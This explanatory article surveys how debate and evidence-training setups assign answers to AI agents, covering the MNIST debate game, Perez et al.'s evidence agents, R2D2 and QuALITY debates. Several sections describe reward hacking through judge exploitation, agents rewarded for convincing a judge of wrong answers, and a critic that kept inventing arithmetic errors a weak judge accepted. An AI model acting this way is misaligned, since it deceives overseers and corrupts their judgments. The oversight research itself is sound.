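# Assigning answers to agents in debate and evidence training

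## Agents that argue for an answer and the rule that assigns it

In debate training and evidence training, an AI system learns to argue for an answer in front of a judge. The system receives a question and one candidate answer, writes an argument or selects quotations supporting that answer, and earns a reward when the judge accepts the answer. Researchers study this mostly as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not do unaided. Whoever sets up the training must also choose an assignment rule, which determines which answer each agent has to defend. This rule affects how often the agent practises arguing for something false and whether anyone has to know the right answer before training starts.

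### A question, a judge and four agents

RACE, a dataset of English exams for Chinese students, includes a short passage about fire and a question about what causes many big fires. The answer options are cigarettes (A), fires starting on their own (B), dry grass (C) and people's carelessness (D). An early sentence states the correct answer, D, almost outright. But the next sentence mentions lighted cigarettes and broken bottles lying on dry grass, and the one after that is about fires that start by themselves, so an advocate of A, B or C also has something to quote. Such plausible wrong options are called distractors.

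Now hide the passage from the judge. The judge sees the question and the options, the agents see everything, and each agent earns its reward by getting the judge to pick its option. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built this arrangement with one agent per option, each choosing a sentence to show to a question-answering model. People who read a single agent's sentence about the fires chose that agent's answer. People who read all four sentences together chose D, without ever seeing the passage. (The researchers picked this example as an illustration. Wrong options did not usually fare so well.)

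The judge may be a person or a model, and usually knows less than the agents or is less capable. Perez and colleagues use evidence agents, which select passages and write nothing themselves. A debater writes its own arguments and faces an opponent who defends another answer and can attack those arguments. A consultant also writes arguments but has no opponent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which the judge can at least question the consultant.

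Debaters often train by self-play, competing against copies of themselves so that the opponent improves along with the debater. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, compared this to how programs got better at chess and Go.

The reward signal is the number that training tries to raise, and here it comes from the judge. Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for the assigned answer and $e$ for everything the judge gets to read, including the opponent's speeches if there is an opponent. In its simplest form the reward is

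$$r = p_J(a \mid q, e),$$

the probability that the judge gives to $a$ after reading $e$. The evidence agents work towards this quantity. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reward a debater's speech with the confidence in its side that they expect the judge to have at the end of the debate. A variant uses votes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (the letters stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback), have a judge model vote eight times on a proposed solution. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic who attacked the solution gets 0.25.

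The formula does not include the correct answer. An agent assigned "dry grass" earns as much for convincing the judge as an agent assigned "carelessness". Truth can affect the reward only through the judge, if true answers are easier to make convincing than false ones, or through the rule that picks $a$.

### Why train an agent to convince

Debate and evidence training would have little point if an answer key were available, because one could train the system on the correct answers directly. Kenton and colleagues (2026) make this point when they explain why their debate training does without the key. Answer keys are lacking where the supervisor is weaker than the system. Arnesen and colleagues give three examples of work that is hard to check: a graduate-level physics solution, which requires an expert; a literature review, which takes a lot of time; and a race condition in code (a bug that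 depends on the timing of events), which takes careful reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that human labels are expensive and that labels from other models can be brittle. A judge's reaction is easier to obtain. Perez and colleagues observe that an agent can learn to convince a judge on questions for which nobody has recorded the answer, even if the judge learned from only a few labelled questions.

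The judge is the weak point because an agent can win by taking advantage of the judge's systematic errors instead of making better arguments. This is called judge exploitation, and it is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without getting better at the task the reward is meant to measure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still describes preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

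Most experiments use questions with known answers because researchers want to compare the win rate (how often the judge accepts an agent's side) with judge accuracy (how often the judge ends up with the correct answer), and measuring accuracy requires an answer key. Once the key is in the dataset, researchers can easily start using it to assign answers to agents as well, almost without noticing. An assignment rule that depends on the key works in these experiments, but it cannot be applied to the questions for which people want debate, because their answers are not known.

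### The debate game and its first experiment

The idea of training agents this way comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In their game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, Irving and his colleagues hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone.

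Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration in advance, but only needs to judge the point at which one side has no further reply. The paper draws an analogy with complexity theory. A judge who can run only efficient checks can settle the problems in the class NP by checking one agent's answer and its supporting evidence. The same judge can settle the problems in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger, and it includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues do not expect practical systems to get that far.

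The authors acknowledge that whether lying is harder depends on the judge. A person who already believes a false statement may not change their mind, whatever the other side brings up. The authors also concede that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds uncomfortably like training it to deceive.

Language models in 2018 were too weak for real debates, so the first experiment used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. The two debaters saw the whole image and revealed one pixel per turn, up to four or six in total. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The researchers fixed the sides, so the honest debater always argued for the true digit and the liar for a wrong one.

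The game had two versions. In the first, the liar named no digit and won if the judge's top guess among all ten digits was wrong. In the second, the liar had to commit to one wrong digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
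| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures give the share of images on which the honest debater won, averaged over who moved first. The honest debater did better when it moved second. With four pixels and no commitment, it won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first.

Commitment helps the honest debater because the liar can no longer change its answer during the debate. Against an uncommitted liar, two or three pixels have to rule out nine digits at once. When the liar commits to one digit, the honest debater can choose its pixels to rule out that digit alone. Having two digits to tell apart instead of ten doesn't quite explain the benefit, since the researchers replayed each image with all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

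The results are weaker evidence about training than they may seem, because neither debater was a trained model. Both chose their moves by a search that tried 10,000 continuations per move and consulted the judge directly, so the experiment estimates how near-perfect play affects one particular judge. The lies that still worked were concentrated in a few digits, with a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels, which prevented them from showing a dark spot where an 8 would have ink.

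In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The researchers fixed the roles for the experiment because if the honest agent beat every available lie, that would show that honesty is the best strategy, and an agent free to choose its answer should then learn to be honest. For a similar game in which human players argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, they recommend assigning sides at random, because two people who chose their own sides might both tell the truth.

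### The assignment rules

Later work has used at least six rules, each of which the table applies to the fire question. The third column covers the key only during training, because measuring the result requires a key under every rule.

| Assignment rule | In the fire question | Who needs the answer key | Share of runs in which an agent must argue for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every option | Four agents argue for A, B, C and D | Nobody | 75% |
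| One random option | One agent argues for, say, B | Nobody | 75% |
| Correct answer only | One agent argues for D | Whoever assigns | 0% |
| Correct and incorrect answer as a pair | One agent argues for D, another for a distractor | Whoever assigns | 50% |
| Always against a proposal | A critic attacks whatever the proposer answered | Nobody | Equal to the proposer's accuracy |
| Chosen by the agent | The agent picks an option and defends it | Nobody | None by force; the agent is wrong as often as it picks wrongly |

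The first two percentages are $(n-1)/n$ for $n$ options of which one is correct. With two options the formula gives 50%, the same as for a balanced pair, but the two cases differ in how the options are chosen. Researchers often cut multiple-choice questions down to two options before the debate begins. Kenton and colleagues (2024) keep the correct answer and one random wrong answer, while Arnesen and colleagues keep the correct answer and the distractor that annotators rated as the best. A coin toss then decides which agent defends which option. The toss doesn't require an answer key, but cutting the options does, because the correct answer has to be kept. If nobody can answer the question, nobody can guarantee that one of the two remaining options is right.

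A critic argues for a wrong answer when it attacks a correct one. If the proposer is right with probability $p$, a critic that always objects argues for a wrong answer with probability $p$, so it does this more often as the proposer improves. In the 2026 experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 74.7%. At that point, a critic that always objected would have attacked a correct answer in about three cases out of four. An evidence agent assigned one of four options at random argues for a wrong answer about as often.

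Subtracting the last column from 100% gives the base rate, the share of cases in which the argued answer is correct. A judge who knows the rule can use this rate as a starting estimate before reading any argument.

### The answer in the prompt, the answer that pays and the answer the agent believes

"The agent's answer" can mean the answer its instructions name, the answer it is rewarded for defending, or the answer the model would give if asked directly. For example, a debater might be instructed to argue for "dry grass" and rewarded according to the judge's confidence in "dry grass". Having read the passage, it may well answer "carelessness" if asked directly, even while it argues for "dry grass".

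The instructions and the reward usually agree, but they can differ. In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues prompted their critic either to present the strongest evidence against the solution or, in the "Honest Broker" version, to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. Under both prompts, they rewarded the critic for every judge vote against the proposer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and the researchers found the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour under either prompt.

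They also tried instructing the proposer to give a wrong final answer. It started out far less accurate than a proposer with normal instructions but climbed to about the same peak, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win votes. With a deliberately weakened judge, however, a critic instructed to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, because the judge kept accepting them. So training overrides a prompt that lowers the agent's reward, but a bad instruction can persist if following it earns reward. The authors call prompted misbehaviour a mild test compared with misbehaviour that a model has learned.

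A debater's beliefs are harder to determine. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object that most debate experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying, even though a speaker lies only if they think the claim is false. This matters for the central claim about debate, that liars are at a disadvantage, because a debater who believes a wrong answer might defend it just as well as its opponent defends the right one.

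One study tested the role of belief by asking four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. It counted a stance as a belief if the model gave it most often over five runs and kept it when the question was reworded, which left 145 of 300 questions. The models then argued before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed. Yet when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the writer's belief as better. The result supports only half of the claim about lying, because none of the questions has a correct answer and the debaters weren't trained. Disbelief seems to make a debater somewhat less persuasive, but the study didn't test whether arguing for a false answer does too.

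The percentages in the table therefore measure how often the key marks an answer as wrong, not how often agents lie. An agent that misreads the passage and believes the answer is "dry grass" is sincere if it is assigned that answer, but not if it is assigned "carelessness". Letting agents choose their answers may not make them sincere, because when Carro and colleagues let their models choose, the models tended to take the side that suited the description of the judge rather than the one they believed.

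## One agent for every answer option, or for one drawn at random

In 2019, Perez and colleagues ran experiments with one agent per answer option. Most of the agents and judges used BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. Drawing one option at random for each question and running a single agent on it takes less compute. When agents work alone, this trains them towards the same goal as running one agent per option, but with a different amount of noise. This is no longer true when several agents present evidence to the judge together.

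### What an evidence agent maximises

Take a passage as a list of sentences $S = [S(1), \ldots, S(m)]$, and a question $Q$ with options $A = [A(1), \ldots, A(n)]$. Perez and colleagues first train the judge in the ordinary way, on questions with known answers. They adjust its parameters $\phi$ to raise $p_\phi(i^* \mid S, Q, A)$, the probability of the correct option $i^*$ given the whole passage. After that the judge stays fixed, and agent $i$ looks for the selection of sentences

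$$E(i) = \arg\max_{E \subseteq S}\; p_\phi(i \mid E, Q, A)$$

that makes option $i$ most probable to a judge who reads only those sentences.

A passage of 18 sentences, about the average in the RACE questions that the researchers showed to people, has more than 260,000 possible selections. The agents therefore choose greedily, one sentence at a time. At step $t$, agent $i$ picks the sentence

$$e_{i,t} = \arg\max_{1 \le e' \le m}\; p_\phi(i \mid \{S(e')\} \cup E(i, t-1), Q, A),$$

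where $E(i, t-1)$ is what it has picked so far. Picking the same sentence twice adds nothing, so an agent can in effect stop when every new sentence would hurt its case. The price of greedy choice is that an agent can miss two sentences that convince only in combination.

A search agent carries out this step literally, showing the judge every sentence and keeping the one with the best response. It needs no training but must consult the judge each time. A learned agent is a BERT model that predicts the judge's reaction from the text, so at test time it picks sentences without consulting the judge. The researchers tried three prediction targets for it: the sentence a search agent would choose, the judge's probability $p(i)$ after reading a given sentence, and the change $\Delta p(i)$ that the sentence causes. All three use ordinary supervised learning, with no reinforcement learning. To save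 time, the learned agents predicted only the judge's reaction to a first sentence and reused the resulting ranking for later picks.

One network serves all the options. A binary indicator in its input marks the answer it should support, and the network turns this indicator into two vectors, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, that rescale and shift its internal features $f$ to $(\gamma * f) + \beta$. Using one model for several roles by specifying the role in the input is called role conditioning. Training a separate network for each option letter would make little sense, since "B" stands for an unrelated answer in each question.

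The agents need no labels, so they can train on more questions than the judge. In some experiments the judge trained on about a tenth of RACE, while the learned agents trained on all of it with the answers removed.

### Alone, all together, or in pairs

In the individual arrangement, each agent selects its evidence independently, and the judge reads one agent's selection at a time. This works well for measuring how well a given answer can be supported.

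In a free-for-all, every agent adds one sentence per turn to a common pool. Agent $i$ still maximises the judge's probability for option $i$, but the judge now reads the whole pool, so the term $E(i, t-1)$ in the greedy rule becomes $E(*, t-1)$, the union of all agents' picks so far. If two agents pick the same sentence, the pool keeps one copy.

A round robin splits the contest into one-on-one rounds. With four options there are six pairs, and each agent takes part in three of them, supplying half of the sentences each time. The final score of option $i$ is its average over those rounds:

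$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} p_\phi(i \mid E(i) \cup E(j), Q, A).$$

Suppose the judge gives "carelessness" a probability of 0.6 against "cigarettes", 0.7 against "dry grass" and 0.8 against fires that start on their own. Its score is the average, 0.7. The scores are used to rank the four options. They need not add up to 1, because the judge can give probability to an option that no agent in the round defends, and each option's average leaves out the rounds in which no agent defends it.

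Only the search agents respond to their opponents in these contests. A learned agent reuses its first ranking, so it picks the same sentences whatever its opponent shows.

### When one random option can stand in for all of them

The following calculation does not come from Perez and colleagues, or from any other paper. It applies standard sampling theory to their individual arrangement.

Let $g(q, i)$ be the gradient from one agent run, meaning the adjustment to the shared network that results from training it to support option $i$ on question $q$. Training on every option uses the average

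$$G(q) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(q, i).$$

If one option is drawn uniformly at random instead, each $g(q, i)$ has probability $1/n$, and the expected gradient is again $G(q)$. The gradient from the drawn option is therefore an unbiased estimate of the all-options gradient, so over many questions both rules push the network in the same direction on average.

They differ in variance. Let $B$ be the variance of $G(q)$ between questions, and $W$ the average variance of $g(q, i)$ between the options within a question. (A real gradient has many components, and $B$ and $W$ then stand for sums over all of them.) A single run on a random question with a random option has variance $B + W$. Now fix a budget of $n$ agent runs. One can spend it on $n$ different questions with one option each, or on one question with all $n$ options:

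$$\text{Var}_{\text{random}} = \frac{B + W}{n}, \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{all}} = B.$$

The random draw has less noise whenever $W < (n-1)B$.

For an example with $n = 4$, imagine just two questions, equally likely, and gradients that are single numbers.

| Gradients on question 1 | Gradients on question 2 | $B$ | $W$ | Four questions, one option each | One question, all four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
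| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6, 8, 10, 12 | 4 | 5 | 2.25 | 4 |
| −1, 3, 7, 11 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 4 |

The question averages are 5 and 9 in both rows, so $B = 4$. In the first row, the options on each question are similar, so running all four is partly repetition, and four new questions would provide more information. In the second row, the options differ widely, and running all of them removes much of the noise. The two budgets perform equally well at $W = 12$, which is the value $W$ would have if two options on the same question were no more alike than two runs on unrelated questions.

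It's not obvious which row real evidence agents resemble. Runs on the same question share a passage, which makes them alike. But the judge's probabilities for a given sentence add up to 1, so a sentence that raises one option's probability must lower another's, which makes the runs differ. Perez and colleagues do not report either variance.

Counting agent runs also leaves out some of the computation, such as judge calls. The judge produces a probability for every option when it reads a sentence, so one call yields training targets for all four agents. If questions are scarce and computation is plentiful, running every option is better, because it removes $W$ from the noise entirely for the same number of questions.

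The equivalence no longer holds when agents share a transcript. Perez and colleagues show a dialogue about the future from DREAM, a set of listening-style exam questions with three options each. For each option, a search agent found a sentence that gave a BERT judge more than 99% confidence in that option, so the three rewards add up to almost 3. If the judge had read all three sentences together, its probabilities would have added up to 1, and at least two of the agents would have done much worse. An agent running alone needs the sentence that is most convincing by itself, but in a free-for-all it needs one that stays convincing when the judge also reads the other agents' sentences. Drawing one option at random and running its agent alone measures only the first ability, however many times it is repeated.

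Training can sample matches from a round robin instead of running all of them, but each draw must pick two options. If the pair is drawn uniformly at random, each agent faces a random opponent, and its reward is an unbiased estimate of its round-robin score. Many debate experiments always include the correct answer in the pair, which changes the mix of opponents and therefore the objective.

When the agents in a free-for-all share one network, their rewards sum to 1 whatever they do, so the gradient of the total reward is zero. Training can make progress only if each agent's reward updates the network through that agent's own choices, with the other agents' choices held fixed.

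### Right answers, wrong answers and guesses

To test whether the evidence influenced people, Perez and colleagues took 100 test questions from each dataset. For every option, they collected five answers from people who saw the question, the options and one sentence chosen by that option's agent. The table gives the percentage of these answers that matched the agent's option.

| Who chose the sentence | RACE, all | RACE, agent's answer right | RACE, agent's answer wrong | DREAM, all | DREAM, agent's answer right | DREAM, agent's answer wrong |
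|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 25.0 | 52.5 | 15.8 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| Human annotators | 41.6 | 75.1 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search agent, smaller BERT judge | 38.4 | 68.4 | 28.4 | 50.5 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Search agent, larger BERT judge | 40.1 | 71.0 | 29.9 | 52.3 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
| Learned agent, predicting $p(i)$ | 42.0 | 74.6 | 31.1 | 50.0 | 77.3 | 36.3 |

On RACE, the best learned agent was as convincing as annotators who had looked for the strongest supporting sentence. (An appendix to the paper puts the annotators at 38.1%. Its own breakdown gives them 46.4% on middle-school and 39.5% on high-school questions, which cannot average to 38.1%, so 41.6% is probably the correct figure.)

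Perez and colleagues stress that the learned agent succeeded more than twice as often for right answers as for wrong ones, 74.6% against 31.1%. Most of that gap existed before anyone read any evidence. People who saw no sentence chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. The agent's sentence added 22.1 points for right answers and 15.3 for wrong ones. The two effects are even closer in terms of odds, since a sentence multiplied the odds of choosing the agent's answer by about 2.7 if that answer was right and 2.4 if it was wrong. With 100 questions, a difference that small could be due to chance.

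On DREAM, however, the same kind of agent added 34.0 points for right answers and only 7.9 for wrong ones, multiplying the odds by about 4.5 and 1.4 respectively. Truth therefore helped the agents a lot on DREAM and barely on RACE. The experiment doesn't show why the datasets differ. A possible clue is that people guessed the right answer without any text more often on RACE than on DREAM, even though RACE has an extra option.

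Some questions can be answered from their wording alone. One RACE question asks which of four statements about deserts is not true, and one of the statements is that there aren't any living things in deserts. The judge chose that statement whatever sentence it read, so no agent could change the result by choosing different evidence.

Another comparison concerns judge exploitation. On RACE the learned agent convinced people more often than the search agent that queried the very judge it was imitating, 42.0% against 38.4%. One would expect the opposite if convincing the judge and finding good evidence were the same thing. The researchers suspect that search sometimes turns up a sentence which sways the judge for no good reason, and that a learned agent is unlikely to predict such quirks. They give an example about the Yueyang Tower, where the question asks for the tower's former name. The search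 agents for two wrong names each found a sentence that persuaded the judge, although neither sentence supports the name in question. The judge recovered when it read all four agents' sentences together. (The caption prints the letter of a wrong option as its answer, apparently by mistake.)

An appendix supports this explanation. The learned agents were best at predicting sentences with a large effect on the judge, and people also tended to find those sentences convincing. On DREAM, which has 14 times less training data, learned and search agents did about equally well.

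The evidence also influenced judges that the agents had not trained against. Each agent chose one sentence per option on the whole RACE test set, and these other judges then read it. When the sentence came from either of the two learned agents that predicted probabilities, they picked the supported answer more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Each agent was still most convincing to its own target judge, and similar judges agreed more with each other. The simplest judges, which scored words by overlap or similarity, got only 30 to 33% of RACE questions right even with the full passage, so agreement with them is a weak sign of quality.

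### Answering from the agents' sentences

A judge might do better with sentences that agents pick out as important for each option than with the full text. Perez and colleagues tested this with a BERT judge trained only on easy material. In one experiment, the judge trained on RACE passages of at most 12 sentences and was tested on passages of at least 27. In another, it trained on middle-school exams and was tested on high-school ones. The agents competed in a round robin and gave the judge 6 to 12 sentences.

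| Training material | Test material | Full passage | Random sentences | Best agents' sentences | Full passage, judge trained on all of RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short RACE passages | Long RACE passages | 44.1% | 44.7% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Short RACE passages | Long DREAM dialogues | 65.0% | 48.2% | 68.9% | 71.2% |
| Middle-school exams | High-school exams | 50.7% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 63.2% |

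The judge struggled with the long RACE passages. A model that never saw the passage scored 40.2%, and the judge scored only four points higher than that with the full text, but ten points higher with the agents' sentences. Random sentences did not help, so shortening the input is not enough by itself.

The gains are modest, and they look slightly larger in the table than they are because the researchers tried several lengths and several kinds of agent, and the fifth column shows only the best results. The 50.2% came from a simple agent that compares averaged word vectors, while BERT-based agents reached 49.6% and 50.0%. On high-school exams, the word-based agents produced almost no gain. Most of the improvement on those exams came from the types of question on which the judge had done worst with the full passage. On easy questions that only require matching words, the judge did better with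 the full passage.

People also answered questions using only the sentences the agents chose. In a free-for-all where each agent picked one sentence, they read an average of 3.3 sentences instead of 18.2 on RACE and 2.4 instead of 12.2 on DREAM, about 20% of the text. With the best agent for each dataset, they answered 73.2% of RACE questions and 83.8% of DREAM questions correctly, compared with 82.3% and 93.0% when they read the full text.

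Even without advocates, people got 69.7% right on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM when they read the sentences most similar to the question, chosen without regard to the options. Several of the agents did worse than that. On DREAM, the agent with the larger BERT judge was the most convincing of all agents in the single-sentence test, but people who read its sentences for all three options got only 75.0% right, compared with 83.8% for the agent with the smaller BERT judge. As the earlier table shows, the larger judge's agent was better at supporting wrong answers and slightly worse at supporting right ones. Averaging the win rate over all options gives both skills equal credit, but only skill at supporting right answers helps the reader.

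### Questions with only one defensible answer

Before settling on exams, Perez and colleagues tried SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a short stretch of the passage. The agents learned to convince the judge only when they supported the correct answer. The researchers mention this as a preliminary result, without figures, and explain it by citing Sugawara and colleagues, who had found that 5 to 20% of questions in datasets of this type have only one candidate answer. For a "when" question about a passage with a single date, no selection of sentences will support another date.

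In that situation, the judge's probability for a wrong answer stays near zero whatever evidence the agent shows. Every sentence the agent could pick scores about the same, so it has nothing to learn from. With four options, this could waste up to three quarters of the training runs, whether agents are assigned to every option or to one drawn at random.

A question would be ideal for oversight if agents could find support only for the correct answer, because the judge could see which agent had found some. But such a question is a poor test of an agent, because the score depends on which answer the agent was assigned. RACE and DREAM avoid this problem because teachers who knew the right answer wrote plausible wrong options, so even this rule for assigning answers depends indirectly on an answer key.

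### Two agents that always take the same side

A yes-or-no question has only two answer options. In *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics*, Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues (2020) applied the debate proposal of Irving and his colleagues to such questions. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, for instance that Richard Feynman lived in Queens. Their system, R2D2, decides whether a new triple is true. One agent always argues that it is true, and the other always argues that it is false.

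An argument is a path through the graph. The agent starts at the subject and follows stored facts from one entity to the next, usually for two steps. Each agent presents three paths, and a neural network acting as judge adds up its representations of all six to estimate whether the triple is true. The judge is not given the subject's identity, so it has to rely on the paths.

For training, the judge also gives each path a separate score $t$, with higher values meaning "true". The agent arguing for "true" receives $t$, and the agent arguing for "false" receives $-t$. The correct classification affects these rewards only through the judge, which trains on labelled triples and keeps training in alternation with the agents, whereas the evidence agents' judge is fixed. The researchers created a plausible false triple for each true one, so each agent defends the wrong side about half the time.

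The agents hardly debate, despite the name. Neither sees the other's paths, and because the judge scores each path separately, neither agent's reward depends directly on what the other has shown. The agents interact only through the judge, which adds up the scores from both sides and learns from both.

The two agents share no weights. Each can specialise in one side, without an input telling it which side to argue, because "true" and "false" mean the same thing in every question, while the meaning of "option B" changes. The disadvantage is that neither agent benefits from what the other learns about finding paths. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not compare this design with a single network that is told its side.

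On FB15k-237, a standard benchmark, R2D2 classified 75.1% of triples correctly, and 76.4% when it started from ready-made representations of the entities. The best competing method reached 73.9%. On the sparser WN18RR, R2D2 matched the best competitor at 80.4%, but only with the ready-made representations.

To check that the agents had taken sides, the researchers trained both and then hid the arguments of one. The judge classified 18.8% more triples as true when it saw only the "true" agent's arguments, and 70.2% fewer when it saw only the "false" agent's. The researchers also gave ten statements to 44 people, with the subject's name hidden and the six paths in random order. Individual answers were correct 81.8% of the time, and the majority was right on nine statements. The exception was whether Margaret Thatcher's religion was Methodism, which the judge also got wrong. She had belonged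 to both the Methodists and the Church of England.

When the researchers read the paths, they found many reasonable arguments but also, "quite often", some that made no intuitive sense. They suspect that agents struggle to find meaningful evidence when they defend the false position. For the claim that Nelson Mandela was an actor, the agent arguing "true" offered that he was a friend of Naomi Campbell, who had dated Leonardo DiCaprio. The opposing agent used the graph's record of his profession, which was lawyer. This resembles a milder form of the SQuAD problem, since the agent can always follow some path through the graph but may not find useful evidence there. A companion paper, *Debate Dynamics for Human-comprehensible Fact-checking on Knowledge Graphs* (2020), uses the same two roles and the same reward.

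A prompt is enough to fix which side a current language model argues. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) instructs the plaintiff to always argue "yes" to the question before the court and the defendant to always argue "no". The defendant reads the plaintiff's argument and looks for its weak points, which R2D2's agents could not do.

### Later systems that gather evidence for every option

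Most later work of this kind keeps one agent per answer option but does not train the agents to persuade. *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (2024) asks a language model to explain why each candidate answer is correct. A critic then challenges each explanation, the agent is told to stand by its answer, and another language model reads all the exchanges and decides. The method relies on language models being able to write a plausible case for an incorrect answer. This removes the difficulty on SQuAD, where an agent limited to quotations gets stuck when the text offers no support. It is slightly worrying, though, that an agent writing freely can produce support anyway.

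Medical exams have become a popular test because the options tend to be diseases or treatments with much in common. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions by Discrimination*, look for what they call differential evidence. If $s(e, o)$ is how strongly a piece of evidence $e$ supports option $o$, ideal evidence for $o_i$ satisfies

$$s(e, o_i) > s(e, o_k) \quad \text{for all } k \neq i.$$

The evidence agents of 2019 had a similar incentive. The judge's probabilities add up to 1, so a sentence that supports two options equally well doesn't raise the probability of either very much.

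Their system picks out the key facts of a case and retrieves textbook passages that mention both a key fact and an option. From these passages, GPT-5 mini writes a short statement for each option, describing the conditions under which that option would stand out. A second, usually weaker model uses these statements to answer the question. The statements raised the average accuracy of five such models on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, from 63.4% to 71.3%. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the statements raised it from 71.6% to 75.5%.

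The comparison with raw text is similar to the result on long RACE passages. Models that reasoned step by step scored 66.4% with the retrieved textbook passages, about five points lower than without them. Those passages averaged 677 words per question, and the statements averaged 109.

GPT-5 mini may work out the answer while writing the statements and reveal it in them. Xiao and colleagues withheld the full case description from GPT-5 mini and tested the models on the statements alone. The models scored 41.1%, far below the 71.3% they scored with everything but about twice what guessing among five options would give. General background notes by GPT-5 mini added only 1.3 points, so extra text from a stronger model is not sufficient. However, the instructions for those notes did not ask GPT-5 mini to tell the options apart, which is when it would be most likely to give the answer away. Xiao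 and colleagues acknowledge that subtle hints may remain.

In *MedJudgeRAG*, Seo, Cho and Kim (2026) train a model to assess answer options instead of defending them. For each option, the model writes down the relevant evidence from retrieved documents and gives a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "insufficient". It then chooses the supported option if there is one and otherwise eliminates contradicted options, relying on its own knowledge if the documents don't determine an answer. GPT-5.1 wrote the training examples without seeing the correct answers, which Seo and colleagues used only afterwards, as one of several checks that reduced 5,500 examples to 3,562.

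The trained Llama 3 8B model scored 66.9% on MedQA, compared with 60.6% for the untrained model without documents and 49.9% with the same documents pasted into its prompt. A smaller Mistral model reached 60.9%, compared with 52.6% and 50.6% for the same baselines. It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from going through the options one by one, because no version was trained on GPT-5.1 examples that reasoned in another way. The verdicts clearly change how an unsupported option is handled, since an evidence agent has to quote something for it, while this model can mark the documents as insufficient.

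*HYPER* (2026) does not treat the answer options equally. It starts from a provisional answer to a medical question and runs three searches: one for evidence that supports this answer, one for criteria that distinguish it from competing answers, and one for background on the striking features of the case. In one of its examples, the provisional answer is wrong, and the second and third searches find evidence about the onset of symptoms that leads the model to the correct answer.

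## Two agents given the correct answer and a wrong one

Four answer options make six possible pairs, three of which contain only wrong answers. A judge cannot decide those debates correctly, so many debate experiments keep only the correct answer and one wrong answer. Every debate then includes the correct answer, and a judge who guessed would pick it half the time on average.

### How researchers build a balanced pair

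The questions usually come from QuALITY, a dataset of four-option questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used it for debates between people, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used it for debates between language models. Arnesen and colleagues then used it to train debaters. The debaters can read the whole text, usually a science-fiction story, but the judge sees only what they write and the passages they quote. Software marks the quotations that match the text word for word, so debaters can choose misleading quotes but cannot pass off invented ones as genuine.

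The researchers use QuALITY's annotations to choose the questions and the pair of answers. One group of annotators answered each question with unlimited time, and another had 45 seconds with the text. The researchers keep questions that everyone in the first group got right and most of the second group got wrong. The first group also named the wrong option they found most plausible, and this "best distractor" becomes the second answer.

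A plausible distractor matters because language models often give up when they have to defend an obvious falsehood. When Khan and colleagues tried other datasets, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, debaters on the wrong side conceded or pointed out the errors in their own arguments. Concessions make debate look better than it is. If the wrong side always gives up, the judge is right every time only because the debaters know the answer and are willing to reveal it.

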